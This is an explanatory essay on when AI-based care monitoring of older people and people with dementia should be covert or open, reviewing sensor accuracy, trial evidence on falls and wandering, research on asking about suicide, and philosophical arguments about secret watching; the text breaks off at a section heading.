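# When an AI Caregiver Should Monitor Someone Covertly and When It Should Ask

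## Monitoring, asking, and the degrees of secrecy between them

Families, care homes and public services use AI systems to watch over people who are old, ill or disabled, usually to learn early when something has gone wrong. The systems use cameras, radar, wearable devices, location tags, microphones and telephone calls. The person being monitored may have agreed to all of this, know about only part of it, or know nothing about it.

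Suppose a man of 82 lives alone, and his daughter notices bruises on his arm that he cannot explain. She wonders whether he is falling at night. She could ask him, ring every morning, or enrol him with a service in which an AI system rings and asks how he slept. She could also buy him a watch that detects falls, slide a pressure sensor under his mattress, or put a radar unit in the bedroom or a camera in the hall. She could discuss any of these devices with him first, mention them in passing, or keep them secret. An AI system already running in the house could likewise ask him about falls, keep collecting data, or alert his daughter, with or without telling him first.

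Monitoring means collecting information about a person's state or behaviour over time without relying on their answers. Asking means seeking the information from the person, in words or in another form they can use, such as a picture card or a nod. Either a human or an AI system can ask. Consent is agreement from someone who understands what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. It requires mental capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it must be made. The father might be able to decide about a bed sensor but not about selling his house, or at breakfast but not when he wakes confused at three in the morning. The law has its own tests for capacity. People who lack capacity still show assent or dissent in what they say and do. For example, a man who keeps pulling off his wristband is fairly clearly objecting to it.

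### What the tools record

*Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 48 studies and sorts the devices into wearables and sensors placed in the person's surroundings. Among the wearables, an accelerometer in a watch or anklet detects steps and sudden changes of motion. An optical sensor measures heart rate from changes in the volume of blood under the skin. Electrodes measure how well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with stress, and researchers have built them into socks to detect agitation before it escalates. All of these work only if the person keeps the device on and, usually, somebody charges it.

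Sensors in the room need no such cooperation, so researchers call this passive sensing. Infrared detectors detect someone moving through a space. Pressure sensors in a bed or floor distinguish lying, sitting and walking. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their reflections, including those from the small chest movements of breathing and heartbeat. It works in the dark and through clothing, and it takes no picture. Cameras record the most, and software can even estimate heart rate from faint changes in skin colour on video. Some cameras, however, keep only depth information (the shape of a body and its distance from the lens) or process the images on the device without sending them anywhere.

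Kadem and colleagues rate room sensors as the better fit for advanced dementia because they work whether or not the person complies. This also matters for secrecy, since a man who dislikes his watch can leave it in a drawer, but he cannot avoid the radar on the wall that way and may never have noticed it.

Some location tags use GPS to report where someone has gone, while others are small radio tags that a nearby reader can detect. Researchers have put radio tags on household objects and used them to work out when a person had eaten a meal or thrown out the rubbish.

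Microphones pick up speech as well as noise. A voice assistant such as Alexa ordinarily waits for its name before handling a request, but care products can analyze much more. According to Home Instead's *Meet Sensi, Your Virtual Care Companion*, Sensi, an audio system that a home-care company offers its clients, sends sound from plug-in pods to a remote server, where software picks out falls, calls for help, low mood and remarks that suggest cognitive decline.

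Check-in calls instead ask people how they are. The South Korean company Naver Cloud runs a system that phones older people, asks about their sleep, medicines and exercise, and alerts a social worker when it detects something unusual. In 2024, according to ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026), Chung Yun-hee, 77, answered such a call while vomiting and in severe pain. She managed a few words and ended the conversation. The system alerted a social worker anyway, and Chung had emergency surgery for a hernia. Madrid's city council has tried similar calls with people over 75 who live alone. More than 5,000 calls led to just over 2,000 completed conversations, and 646 people asked the council to follow up.

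### What AI adds

Motion detectors and telephones long predate AI, but one change AI has brought is that systems can infer more from data that look trivial. *Can Artificial Intelligence Solve the Caregiving Crisis?*, from AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, gives two examples. How often someone opens an internet-connected fridge is a clue to whether they are eating, and flicking through television channels is a clue to alertness. Guangzhou uses water and electricity meters. Software learns each household's usual consumption and raises an alert when it stops or surges, according to *老有所依｜毫米波雷达走进卧室，AI打开养老新世界* (林 and 乐, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. In one case, two hours of continuous water flow led staff to telephone a 76-year-old, who was staying with relatives and had left a tap dripping.

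*Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (Vilor-Tejedor, van Vorstenbosch and Evans, 2026) describes models that combine sleep regularity, walking, speech and daily activity to estimate a person's risk of dementia or track its course. These estimates are probabilities, not diagnoses. Still, a family that bought a sensor to detect falls could end up with an estimate of the father's dementia risk that he has never heard.

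AI has also reduced the human time needed to check on people. ICT&health calculated that giving every resident of the Netherlands aged 65 or over a five-minute call each day would take about 313,000 hours of talk daily, or some 63,000 full-time staff if each spent five hours a day on the telephone. An AI system can hold those conversations in parallel and pass on only the ones that need a person. Software can also process images of a father's bedroom indefinitely, while his daughter can't stay up every night to watch them.

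A system with a voice can now mention to the father that he got up four times last night and ask whether he feels unwell, whereas an old-fashioned alarm could only go off. Whoever sets up the system therefore has to decide when it should speak to him and when it should only record.

### The scale of secrecy

How much a person knows about monitoring varies by steps. From the most secret to the least, they run roughly as follows.

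1. Hidden. The daughter puts a camera inside a clock so that her father will not find it. This is covert monitoring: someone has arranged things so that the person does not know.
2. Undisclosed. One fall monitor in AARP's article, the Cherish Serenity, looks like an audio speaker and stands on a dresser or coffee table. Anyone can see it. If nobody explains to the father what it is, the monitoring is undisclosed.
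3. Told once and forgotten. The father has dementia. His daughter explained the bed sensor in March and he said that was fine. By June he has no memory of the conversation, and the sensor is still running.
4. Told in general, but not about a particular inference. He knows that the pod in the kitchen picks up falls. He does not know that the software also sorts his remarks for signs of low mood and failing memory. Companies may not tell users when AI is interpreting their voice, gestures or behaviour, according to FPF's *Tech to Support Older Adults and Caregivers*, which draws on a review of 50 products by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank.
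5. Openly told. A care home fits a bed sensor in every room and explains to each resident, in words they can follow, what it records and who gets the alerts. It does not offer them a choice.
6. Agreed to. In Jeongeup, a rural area of South Korea, 2,990 people with an average age of 78 agreed to use an AI check-in service, in a pilot study that *Who is left behind?* describes.

Monitoring counts as open when someone has told the person about it in a way they can understand. It can be open without their agreement, as in the care home.

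The order is rough, and the forgetful father is hard to place in it. His daughter hid nothing from him, but when he gets up in the night he knows no more about the sensor than a man with a camera hidden in his clock knows about the camera. Still, he once agreed to the sensor, while the other man was never asked. A household's place on the scale can also change without anyone touching the device. If the manufacturer adds a new inference in a software update and nobody tells the father, he no longer knows everything the device does, even if he did before.

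Whether people can see a monitoring device is a poor guide to whether they know what it does. Guangzhou's officials describe their meter scheme as "unfelt" monitoring because it requires nothing of the person and does not disturb them. But the scheme is voluntary, and some older people have told the officials they worry about the data, so people can know about monitoring they cannot see, and can refuse it. Conversely, the father may dust the speaker-shaped radar on the dresser every week without knowing what it does.

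Manufacturers have a reason other than deceit for making monitoring devices blend in. Sam Yang, the head of the radar company Xandar Kardian, told AARP that cameras and wearables are "a constant reminder that they're weak and need help". Yang sells the alternative, but the point is fair, and many people would rather have a plain box than a pendant around their neck. However, people have no reason to wonder about a plain box, so the less a device looks like a monitor, the more important it is that somebody explains it.

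### Why the choice is wider than "covert or ask"

A choice between secret watching and asking combines two decisions that the daughter can make separately: where the information comes from and what the person knows about its collection. She can change either decision as the night goes on.

A case from Wuxi in eastern China, which 林 and 乐 also report, is close to the one she fears. At 1:10 a.m. on 16 February 2026, a radar device in an elderly woman's home sent an alert that she had left her bed. An operator checked the data, saw that nobody was near the device and rang her three times to ask if she was all right. The operator rang her family at 1:15 only because she had not answered. By 1:26 they had reached the house and found that she had slipped in the living room and grazed herself, and three minutes later the operator called an ambulance.

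The AI can instead start with conversation and use sensors only if that has not settled the matter. Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues mention that people with dementia and their carers, if they helped design these systems, could choose trade-offs such as "check-in" prompts in place of continuous monitoring. There is also the question, to be answered first, of whether the father would accept a sensor at all.

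A system that asks questions can also monitor. Chung Yun-hee told the caller almost nothing, but the system still raised the alarm. If software analyses how people speak as well as what they say, someone who thinks the call is a friendly chat is like the father with the kitchen pod, who knows about the system but not what it infers.

### Whom the system watches and who receives the information

A sensor in a home rarely records only one person. Home Instead's list of what Sensi detects includes visits by health workers, "positive interactions" between carer and client, and tense moments such as a client resisting care. Sensi therefore observes the paid carer for the whole shift. It also observes a neighbour who drops in for coffee, though to a lesser extent, and a camera in the hall would record both of them. The degree of secrecy can differ for each person. If the daughter is entirely open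 with her father about an audio monitor but never mentions it to the woman who washes him, the monitoring is open towards him and undisclosed or covert towards her.

It also matters who receives the information. Sensi's urgent alerts go to the care agency, the radar alert in Wuxi went to a company's operator, and Naver's alerts go to a social worker. Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues warn that data may also pass between families, clinicians, insurers and commercial platforms without transparent oversight. A father may be happy for a night nurse to know how often he goes to the lavatory but not want his daughter to know, and he may object most of all to an insurer knowing. If he is told about the sensor but not about who sees its output, he lacks much of the information he would want to consider.

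FPF found that in many cases a caregiver, who may be a relative, a home health aide or a neighbour, starts using the product and accepts its data practices. The company then has a record of consent, even though the person being monitored may not have given any.

### How widely people use these systems

AARP counts 51 million people in the United States who care for someone aged 50 or over, and nearly one in four of them care for a person with memory problems or dementia. According to AARP's *Applied AgeTech in Real Life* (2026), 26% of Americans over 50 who have been carers use a location detector, 12% use motion sensors, 12% use remote patient monitoring and 12% use emergency response systems. *Caregiving in the US 2025* (2025), a survey that AARP sponsors, found that 25% of family carers used remote monitoring, up from 13% in 2020.

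NORC's *Spotlight on Health* (2025), by a research organisation at the University of Chicago, gives a lower figure. In December 2025 it found that 12% of unpaid carers used health and safety monitoring such as remote tracking and fall detection, and that another 18% were considering it. This does not really conflict with the higher figure, because NORC reached only 321 carers, some of them looking after children, and 59% gave five hours a week or less, so many had little reason to install a sensor. The obstacle to using technology that carers named most often (23%) was that the person they cared for was unwilling or unable to use it. A sensor that needs nothing from the person avoids that obstacle, whether the person is unable or unwilling.

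British figures are less certain. Telecare is the British term for alarms and sensors that connect a home to outside help. Centre for Care's *On hold* (2025) estimates that 1.8 million people use it, and the UK government's *Telecare National Action Plan* gives 2 million. In a reply on Parallel Parliament's *Voice Over Internet Protocol* page, the government attributes its best estimate to an industry association and says that data are limited. Both totals include users of pendant alarms, which send a signal only when the wearer presses the button and so are not monitoring in the sense above.

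AI check-in calls have spread fastest in South Korea. Naver's CLOVA CareCall had 30,000 users in August 2024, twice as many as a year earlier, across 128 cities, counties and districts, according to asiae.co.kr. Naver now says the service reaches over half of the country's local governments.

In the American surveys, carers reported what they use. NORC's questions on caregiving did not cover whether the person being monitored knew the device was there.

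## What can be learned by asking and what by sensors

The usual argument for monitoring is that people cannot or will not say what is wrong with them. The father with the bruises may have forgotten his falls, or he may remember them and keep quiet because he thinks his daughter will want him in a care home. In both cases, a sensor seems like the only way to find out. This argument is fairly strong for falls and much weaker for suicidal thoughts and pain. For wandering, its strength depends on what the daughter wants to know.

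Researchers test questions and sensors for sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the question or sensor detects. Specificity is the share of people without the problem whom it correctly does not flag. These two measures are not enough to work out how likely an alert is to be right, because that also depends on how common the problem is.

### Falls

Researchers can test how well people remember falls by asking them to keep a diary and later comparing it with what they recall. Romli, Mackenzie and colleagues (2021) did this in *Comparison of Retrospective and Prospective Falls Reporting Among Community-Dwelling Older People*. Their participants were 268 Malaysians aged 65 or over, without dementia, who had fallen at least twice, or hurt themselves in a fall, in the previous year. For 127 of them, the researchers had both diary entries and an answer from a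 clinic visit after 12 months. Of the 56 who had noted a fall in the diary, 18 (32%) said at the visit that they had not fallen. Another 17 people reported a fall at the visit but had noted none in the diary. Romli and colleagues count these as over-reporting, but participants returned only 46% of the monthly diaries, so some of those falls may well have happened in a month with no diary.

In a second, healthier group, 30 of 31 people gave answers that matched their calendars. But those 31 were the only ones out of 280 who returned the calendar, so they were probably unusually careful.

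*Validity of 12-Month Falls Recall in Community-Dwelling Older Women* compares what 2,096 women recalled about their falls after a year with their daily records, and 82% of their answers matched. Recall was poor among the women who fell most, the ones a family would most want to know about. Of the 32 who had recorded more than four falls, half did not recall falling repeatedly.

People with dementia are more likely to forget falls, and relatives can't fully make up for this. In *Falls in advanced old age*, a Cambridge study of people over 90, other people reported falls for the most impaired participants but may not have known about every one. Some participants with milder impairment had nobody to report for them.

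Remembering a whole year of falls is hard, but the daughter could ask every morning. These studies also cannot separate forgetting from concealment. Someone who hides a fall from his family might leave it out of a diary too, in which case the diaries undercount falls. Others may not think a fall is worth mentioning, since, as Romli and colleagues point out, some older people regard falling as a normal part of ageing. What people disclose also depends on whether they trust the person asking.

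Fall detectors look almost perfect in the laboratory. *A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* cites one with 99.05% sensitivity and 99.68% specificity. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* describes a prototype wearable that correctly classified all 105 movements made by seven participants, including 35 falls, though the participants fell on purpose. *The evolution of trends and technology in wearable sensors*, a review covering people with neurodegenerative diseases, reports more varied results for wearables, with sensitivity between 60% and 100% and specificity between 67% and 100%.

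The best test on real falls is small but recent. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of depth cameras on the ceilings of rooms in a Tokyo care home for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders. Software in each camera tracked 18 points on the resident's body and sent an alert when their movement looked like a fall. Two researchers who did not know what the AI or the staff had reported then watched 6,272 hours of recordings and counted 74 falls among six residents.

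The AI detected 39 of the 74 falls (53%), while staff had recorded 21 (28%). Fewer than half of the AI's alerts (45%) were correct. Kamo and colleagues updated the software after the first four participants, and the updated version detected 23 of 34 falls (68%) among new participants. The share of correct alerts did not improve (42%).

So staff missed most of the falls, and an imperfect camera found nearly twice as many as they did. The residents may still have been able to report their falls, since most scored well on a standard test of memory and thinking, with a median of 28 out of 30. Staff logged a fall if they saw it, heard a bang or learned of it from the resident, but the study did not include a daily question about falls. Kamo and colleagues therefore compared a camera with waiting to be told, and asking every day might have closed some of the gap.

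Other sensors have similar problems outside the laboratory. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (Lahr, Schulze and colleagues, 2025) cites a false alarm rate of 32% for a bed sensor on a geriatric ward and over 50% for radar fall detection in nursing homes. One study that Kadem and colleagues reviewed found that a wearable device on the ankle counted slow walkers' steps much more accurately than one on the wrist, where most people would wear it.

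### Mood and suicidal thoughts

Many people avoid asking about suicide because they fear that the question could plant the idea. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a 2015 survey in which 65% of ethics committee members were concerned that suicide research might increase the risk. If they were right, that would be a serious reason to infer mood from sensors instead of asking about suicide.

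Asking people about suicide does not appear to make them more suicidal. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combines 18 studies in which people answered questions about suicide or saw material about it. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly afterwards (by 0.13 standard deviations), and the odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29% lower. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017), which combines 13 articles, finds no significant harm from asking.

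The small improvement is weak evidence that asking helps, because the figure for suicidal thoughts compares people before and after, and people who join a study at a low point often feel better later anyway. But if asking did serious damage, these reviews should show some sign of it. They cover research participants in general, so they are only indirect evidence about an 82-year-old man with dementia or about questions asked by a machine. Still, fear of planting the idea of suicide is a poor reason to watch someone instead of asking.

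Asking has limits, however. McCabe, Garside and colleagues (2016), in *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts*, cite a British national inquiry's finding that mental health services had rated most people who died by suicide as low risk at their last contact. Some may have denied having suicidal thoughts, some may have got worse later, and some may not have been asked. McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017), in *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, examined recordings of 319 British outpatient mental health visits and found exchanges about suicidal thoughts in only 77.

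Software that infers mood may miss suicidal thoughts if it doesn't ask about them. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* tests AI that reads what people with symptoms such as depression and anxiety write about themselves. A short version of the assessment was accurate overall but seemed to miss suicidal thoughts, and it improved significantly when the researchers added a direct question about suicide. Part of that gain arose because the AI was scored against ratings by therapists who had paid special attention to suicide. But it is also plausible that people rarely volunteer suicidal thoughts because of the stigma. A motion sensor would have far less information than this AI, which at least had people's answers to questions about how they felt.

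Mood-sensing models also tend to do worse on new people than on the people whose data trained them. A model that has learned to associate getting up at four in the morning with depression may misjudge a retired baker who has done so all his life. One remedy is to compare each person with their own past. A home-monitoring system tested in Australia does this for daily activities such as washing and preparing meals, using each resident's first 21 days as the baseline (Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life*). This approach would avoid the error with the baker, but it would not help a man who was already depressed when the sensors were installed, because his baseline would reflect his depression.

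A sensor can detect that the father has stopped getting out of bed before noon, but not whether he is depressed, has the flu or is reading in bed. The change is a good reason to ask him how he is.

### Pain and wellbeing in dementia

Nobody else can observe the father's pain directly, so his own report, where he can give one, is the best evidence of it. A camera can record a grimace and a bed sensor a restless night, but a bad dream or a full bladder could cause either. Skin sensors that detect stress have the same problem, since pain, fear and irritation can all raise the reading.

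Dementia gradually removes the ability to report on one's own condition. Someone who can't say how he slept last week may still be able to say, or show by pointing, that his hip hurts now. A yes-or-no question about the present is much easier for him to answer than a question about the past month.

It is harder to say how severe dementia must be before such answers become unreliable, partly because studies often exclude the people whose reliability is in doubt. Romli and colleagues excluded people with dementia from their high-risk group, Kamo and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 10 out of 30 on the memory test, and Lu and colleagues excluded people too impaired to consent. A single cut-off would be a poor guide anyway, since the same man may answer reliably about his hip but not about his medicines.

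ATTILA, the largest trial of home technology in dementia, gives a reason to keep asking. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living* (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, which gave 495 people in England either a full package of devices or a basic one. The two groups' average scores on a version of the same test were 17 and 19 out of 30, well into the range of dementia. Participants and their carers each filled in a short questionnaire about the participant's health, which included a question about pain or discomfort.

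People with the full package rated their own health lower than the others did after one year and after two, but the carers' ratings showed no significant difference in quality of life between the groups. If the researchers had relied on carers alone, they would have seen no problem. The result is shaky, because many of the participants' own ratings were missing by then and the change since the start of the trial did not differ between the groups. It still gives some reason not to substitute a relative's impression for the person's own.

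Sensors are more promising where an illness has physical signs that the person may not mention. *Can Intelligent Monitoring Help Older Adults Live Safely at Home Longer?* (Congdon, 2026) describes a Canadian system, CHAH, that is testing sensors to count toilet flushes. If the count rises and a mattress pad detects a slightly raised temperature, the company sends a nurse within an hour to test for a urinary infection. This account comes from the company's founder, Robert Stanley, and the article gives no figures on how often the alerts are right.

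### Wandering and getting lost

Asking is least useful when someone is already lost. He may not realise he is lost, and there may be nobody with him to ask. A GPS tag can tell his daughter where he is if he is carrying it and someone has charged it. *Wandering as a Sociomaterial Practice* (Wherton, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2018) describes several tags, most of which run for about 48 hours. One fits into the insole of a shoe, so a person could carry it for months without knowing.

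A tag's location reading, however, doesn't show whether the wearer is lost. The usual system raises an alert whenever the wearer leaves an area marked as safe, even if they are only going to see a friend. This makes it hard to give a single figure for how accurately tags detect wandering. Even estimates of how many people with cognitive impairment wander range from 12% to 60%, according to Wherton and colleagues, because researchers define and record wandering differently. *Monitoring night‐time safety in households with dementia using ambient sensing technologies* (Serban, Horrocks and colleagues, 2025), which develops rules for detecting night-time risks from sensors in the home, uses the 60% figure.

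Wherton and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 5% of wandering episodes end in physical harm. If a tag raised an alert for every episode, about 19 in 20 alerts would be for walks that caused no physical harm, though the person might have been frightened. The researchers studied seven people in London who had been given trackers and found that they often enjoyed wandering and found it worthwhile. Their safety while wandering depended heavily on what the people around them knew about them and the places they went.

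Much of that knowledge comes from conversation. If the daughter asks her father where he likes to walk and why, she can mark out an area that includes the allotment and the café, and she will get fewer pointless alerts. She still needs the tag to know when he takes a wrong turn.

### What happens when a sensor watches 1,000 people

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 older people have a problem such as repeated falls in a given week. A sensor with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity correctly raises an alert for 18 of the 20. It also raises false alarms for 5% of the other 980, or 49 people. Only 18 of the 67 alerts, or 27%, are correct, despite the sensor's high sensitivity and specificity.

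Suppose that an AI system or a nurse then asks each of those 67 people about the problem, and that asking has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. About 14 of the 18 people who have the problem say yes, and so do about 5 of the 49 who don't. Roughly three-quarters of the remaining alerts are now correct, but asking misses about 4 real cases, in addition to the 2 that the sensor missed.

| Method | Real cases found (of 20) | False alarms | People monitored | People asked |
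|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor only | 18 | 49 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Asking only | 16 | 98 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Sensor first, then ask those with an alert | 14 | 5 | 1,000 | 67 |
| Ask first, then monitor those who say yes | 14 | 5 | 114 | 1,000 |
| Do both for everyone and act on either | 19 to 20 | 142 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last three rows assume that the two methods make their mistakes independently. This means that people with the problem whom the sensor misses are no more likely to answer no than others who have it, and likewise for false alarms among people without the problem. In practice, the mistakes may overlap. A man who slides slowly off the sofa may not trigger the sensor and may not think of it as a fall either. Acting on either signal would then find fewer people than the table suggests.

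The order of asking and sensing doesn't change the final accuracy here, but asking first greatly reduces how many people live with a sensor, since 886 never need one. Asking first works only for problems that last or come back, because a sensor installed on Thursday can't confirm a fall that happened on Tuesday. It also doesn't help someone who says he is fine on Monday and has fallen by Wednesday.

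If the AI asks the father whether he fell at two in the morning after a sensor suggests he did, it reveals that something was monitoring him then. A family that wants to keep the sensor secret must either have the AI ask something vaguer, which will probably work less well, or do without the follow-up question. In the example, that question removes 44 of the 49 false alarms.

The system should give a "no" less weight when more is at stake. If the problem is poor sleep, the system can reasonably take his word for it. If he may have broken his hip, four extra missed cases are too many, and silence should count as a reason to send someone, as it did for the woman in Wuxi.

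Alerts in real homes can be even less informative than in the example. In *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service for ≥ 75-year-olds*, Zoellick, Lech and colleagues (2025) followed people in and around Berlin who had eight motion sensors at home and a necklace that detected falls. In a year the system produced 1,897 alarms, of which 22 (about 1%) were emergencies in which the person needed help. That percentage slightly exaggerates the problem, because the total includes several hundred tests and technical messages. But half of all the alarms were accidental, and none of the 14 triggered by unusual patterns in the sensor data led to anything.

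The Tokyo cameras did better partly because the residents fell so often, each about once every three and a half days on average. The cameras also raised a false alarm for each resident every five or six days. If the father fell twice a year and a camera in his home raised false alarms at the Tokyo rate, his daughter would get about 65 false alarms a year and one correct alert. He might set off fewer because he does not have Parkinson's disease, but she would still soon be tempted to turn off her phone at night.

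### Whether monitoring improves people's lives

Detecting a problem is useful only if somebody can then act on it. The ATTILA trial tested this most directly. Between 2013 and 2016, Howard and colleagues randomly assigned people with dementia to one of two groups. One group received whatever devices an assessment had recommended, including reminders, monitors and detectors. The other received at most smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm. The main question was whether the full package would let people live at home longer.

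The full package made no significant difference to how soon people moved into care. At any given time, people who had it were moving into care at 84% of the rate of the others, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 63% to 112%, so the package could usefully delay the move or slightly hasten it. Similar numbers of people had a fall recorded as a serious event, 86 in one group and 88 in the other. *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well-being*, which covers the trial's first six months, finds no significant difference in carers' burden, anxiety or depression.

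The reasons people moved into care differed between the two groups, although the numbers are small. Wandering was the reason for 5 people with the full package and 13 with the basic one, while worries about safety were the reason for 12 and 4 respectively. Howard and colleagues suggest that the devices may have made families more aware of risks and so brought the move forward. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, based partly on interviews with staff, carers and users, also reports that activity data sometimes raised new worries. If the father keeps quiet about his falls because he is afraid of being moved to a care home, his fear may be justified.

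People in ATTILA often received devices that did not match the needs identified in their assessments, which is a serious weakness of the trial. Howard and colleagues reply that this is how English social care works in practice. So the trial is better evidence about the service people were getting than about what well-chosen sensors could achieve.

Newer trials have not shown a clear benefit from home sensors. In *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies' Influence on Home Care Clients' Ability to Stay*, Donelle, Hiebert and colleagues (2025) randomised 313 pairs of older people and carers in Canada. In Ontario, older people with motion sensors, door alarms and similar devices had a 30% lower risk of moving to a higher level of care, while in Nova Scotia their risk was 10% higher. Neither result was statistically significant. The researchers had planned for 480 pairs, so they could easily have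 missed a real benefit. In Berlin, Zoellick and colleagues found no significant difference in emergencies or hospital stays between 180 people with sensors and 708 similar people without them.

The Australian trial is the most encouraging. Lu and colleagues analysed 130 people and found a small improvement in quality of life, measured by a social care questionnaire, after six months. By 12 months the difference was smaller and no longer significant, and there was no effect on depression or on people's ability to look after themselves. Care staff checked the data on working days and contacted anyone whose activity looked unusual for two days running. The system combined sensing with asking, so any benefit may have come from the telephone calls as much as from the sensors.

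*Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* finds that only one of nine studies in hospitals and care homes reported a significant drop in falls, and none of the four that counted injuries found a significant reduction in them. Lahr and colleagues mention preliminary results in which sensors halved the number of falls, so the evidence on falls could change. The safety evidence for cameras on psychiatric wards is also disputed.

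Some of these disappointing results are to be expected, because a detector that goes off when the father is already on the floor cannot prevent the fall. It can shorten the time he lies there. Staff, carers and users in *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* said that sensors shortened that time, and Lahr and colleagues cite a study in which help came sooner. None of the four home trials used time on the floor as its main outcome, so they may have missed the benefit that matters most to someone who lives alone.

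The trials also tested fairly old equipment. Better AI should reduce false alarms, but someone still has to be available to respond at night. In all four trials the participants had consented, or in Canada sometimes a substitute decision-maker had. Even a clear benefit would have applied only to monitoring that someone had agreed to, and the trials provide no evidence that keeping it secret would make it work better.

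## Whether secret watching wrongs a person who never finds out

A daughter who hides a camera in her father's clock may think it can't harm him if he never finds out. The philosopher David Boonin (2017) discusses a much worse use of the same defence. Gerald Foos, who owned a motel in the Denver area, reportedly spent several decades secretly watching his guests' intimate lives. He insisted this was "harmless" because they didn't know about it.

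The daughter's motives are far better than Foos's. But if he was right that people lose nothing when they never learn they were watched, the only thing wrong with a hidden camera is the risk that someone finds it.

Harming someone is different from wronging them. A neighbour who borrows a car without asking and returns it washed, with a full tank, has wronged the owner without obviously harming him. Secret watching that nobody discovers might also wrong a person without obviously harming them, or it might neither harm nor wrong them.

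### Benn's argument from respect

The best-known argument that secret watching is wrong even when it does no harm comes from the philosopher Stanley Benn's *Privacy, Freedom, and Respect for Persons*, first published in 1971.

1. A person chooses what to do in the light of what he believes about his situation.
2. Whether anyone is watching is part of that situation, because it affects what he takes himself to be doing.
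3. A secret watcher deliberately makes his belief about this false.
4. To falsify the beliefs someone acts on, for reasons that are not his own, is to fail to respect him as a person who makes choices.

Suppose the father talks to his dead wife at the kitchen table every evening, thinking he is alone. If he knew about the camera, he might go into another room or say nothing. On Benn's view, his daughter has wronged him even if she never plays the recording, because he never got to decide whether to do this in front of a camera.

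People rely on many beliefs without thinking about them, such as the belief that the floor will hold. The first premise can therefore apply to the father even though he isn't assessing his situation as he walks to the lavatory at three in the morning. A fairer test is whether he would act differently if he knew about the camera. If he would close the door or put on a dressing gown, he was relying on the belief that nobody could see him. If he would carry on as before, Benn's argument is much weaker, but then his daughter could have told him about the camera without any downside.

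The second and third premises fit some kinds of secrecy better than others. Hiding a camera inside a clock is meant to give the father a false belief, while a radar unit left unexplained on the dresser may leave him with no belief about it at all. *SHAPE*, a framework for judging when influence is ethical (Bezou-Vrakatseli et al., 2023), similarly distinguishes secrecy, described broadly as one side having more information than the other, from deception, described more narrowly as intentionally causing a false belief. It also cites a proposed duty to take care not to cause false beliefs, including by omission. If there is such a duty, the daughter breaches it if her father thinks the radar is a loudspeaker and she doesn't correct him, though hiding a camera is worse.

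The fourth premise is too broad as it stands. Friends who plan a surprise party deliberately give someone false beliefs, but hardly anyone thinks they have failed to respect him, presumably because he would endorse their reasons and will soon learn the truth. The daughter can claim that her father would endorse her reasons, since he doesn't want to lie injured on the floor either, but she can't claim that he will learn the truth if she intends never to tell him.

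*Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009) rejects the argument altogether. It defines perfect voyeurism as covert watching or listening that nobody ever discovers or publicises, and argues that there is nothing wrong with it. It claims that Benn and two later philosophers, Daniel Nathan and James Moor, fail to show otherwise, and that the feeling that it must be wrong is just a stubborn intuition. It adds that voyeurism that is discovered can do grave harm and deserves severe punishment.

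On this position, whether someone has done wrong depends largely on luck. Two daughters could hide identical cameras in clocks for identical reasons, and only the one whose father opened the clock would have done anything wrong. A defender could answer that both daughters wrongly risked hurting their fathers' feelings. That is reasonable, but it means that hardly any real use of a hidden camera is acceptable, because nobody can know in advance that a recording will stay secret. A system that sends audio to a company's server, where staff may handle it and hackers may steal it, is far from perfect voyeurism.

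### When the person has advanced dementia

Benn's argument is weakest for someone whose choices no longer depend on beliefs about who is watching. A woman with advanced dementia may hum, walk the corridor and eat when offered food, and behave the same way whether or not anyone else is in the room. A hidden camera doesn't falsify any belief she acts on, so any objection to secretly watching her must rest on something other than Benn's argument.

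Not everyone with advanced dementia is like her. Joel Feinberg's *Autonomy, Sovereignty and Privacy* (1983) distinguishes autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself, which comes in degrees, from autonomy as the actual condition of governing oneself. A man may be unable to follow an explanation of what a camera does and still pull the blanket over himself when a nurse walks in. He minds who sees him, and he acts on whether he thinks somebody is there. When he believes nobody is watching, a hidden camera makes that belief false, even though he could never have legally consented to the camera or refused it.

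There is also a problem with citing advanced dementia as a reason for secrecy. Hiding a camera is useful mainly when the person would react to discovering it by, for example, objecting, avoiding the room or unplugging it. Someone who would do those things because he understands that he is being watched is still making choices based on his beliefs, so Benn's argument applies to him. It doesn't apply to the woman in the corridor, but there is no need to hide a camera from her.

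One exception is a person who doesn't understand what a device is for but finds it frightening, perhaps because of a blinking light. Moving it out of sight spares her the fright without taking away a choice she could have made about being watched. Her family and the staff can still know where it is.

In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, researchers asked people with dementia and family carers about technology that reads emotions from video. A man with dementia, whom they call Mr. Schwarz, objected on behalf of someone who sees the camera, understands what it means and feels watched. A family carer went further, saying that people with dementia might not notice, but "the bottom line is that you're being filmed all the time". Benn's argument can't fully support the carer's objection, because she thinks the filming matters even when it doesn't affect what the person believes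 or does.

### Expectations that conventions support

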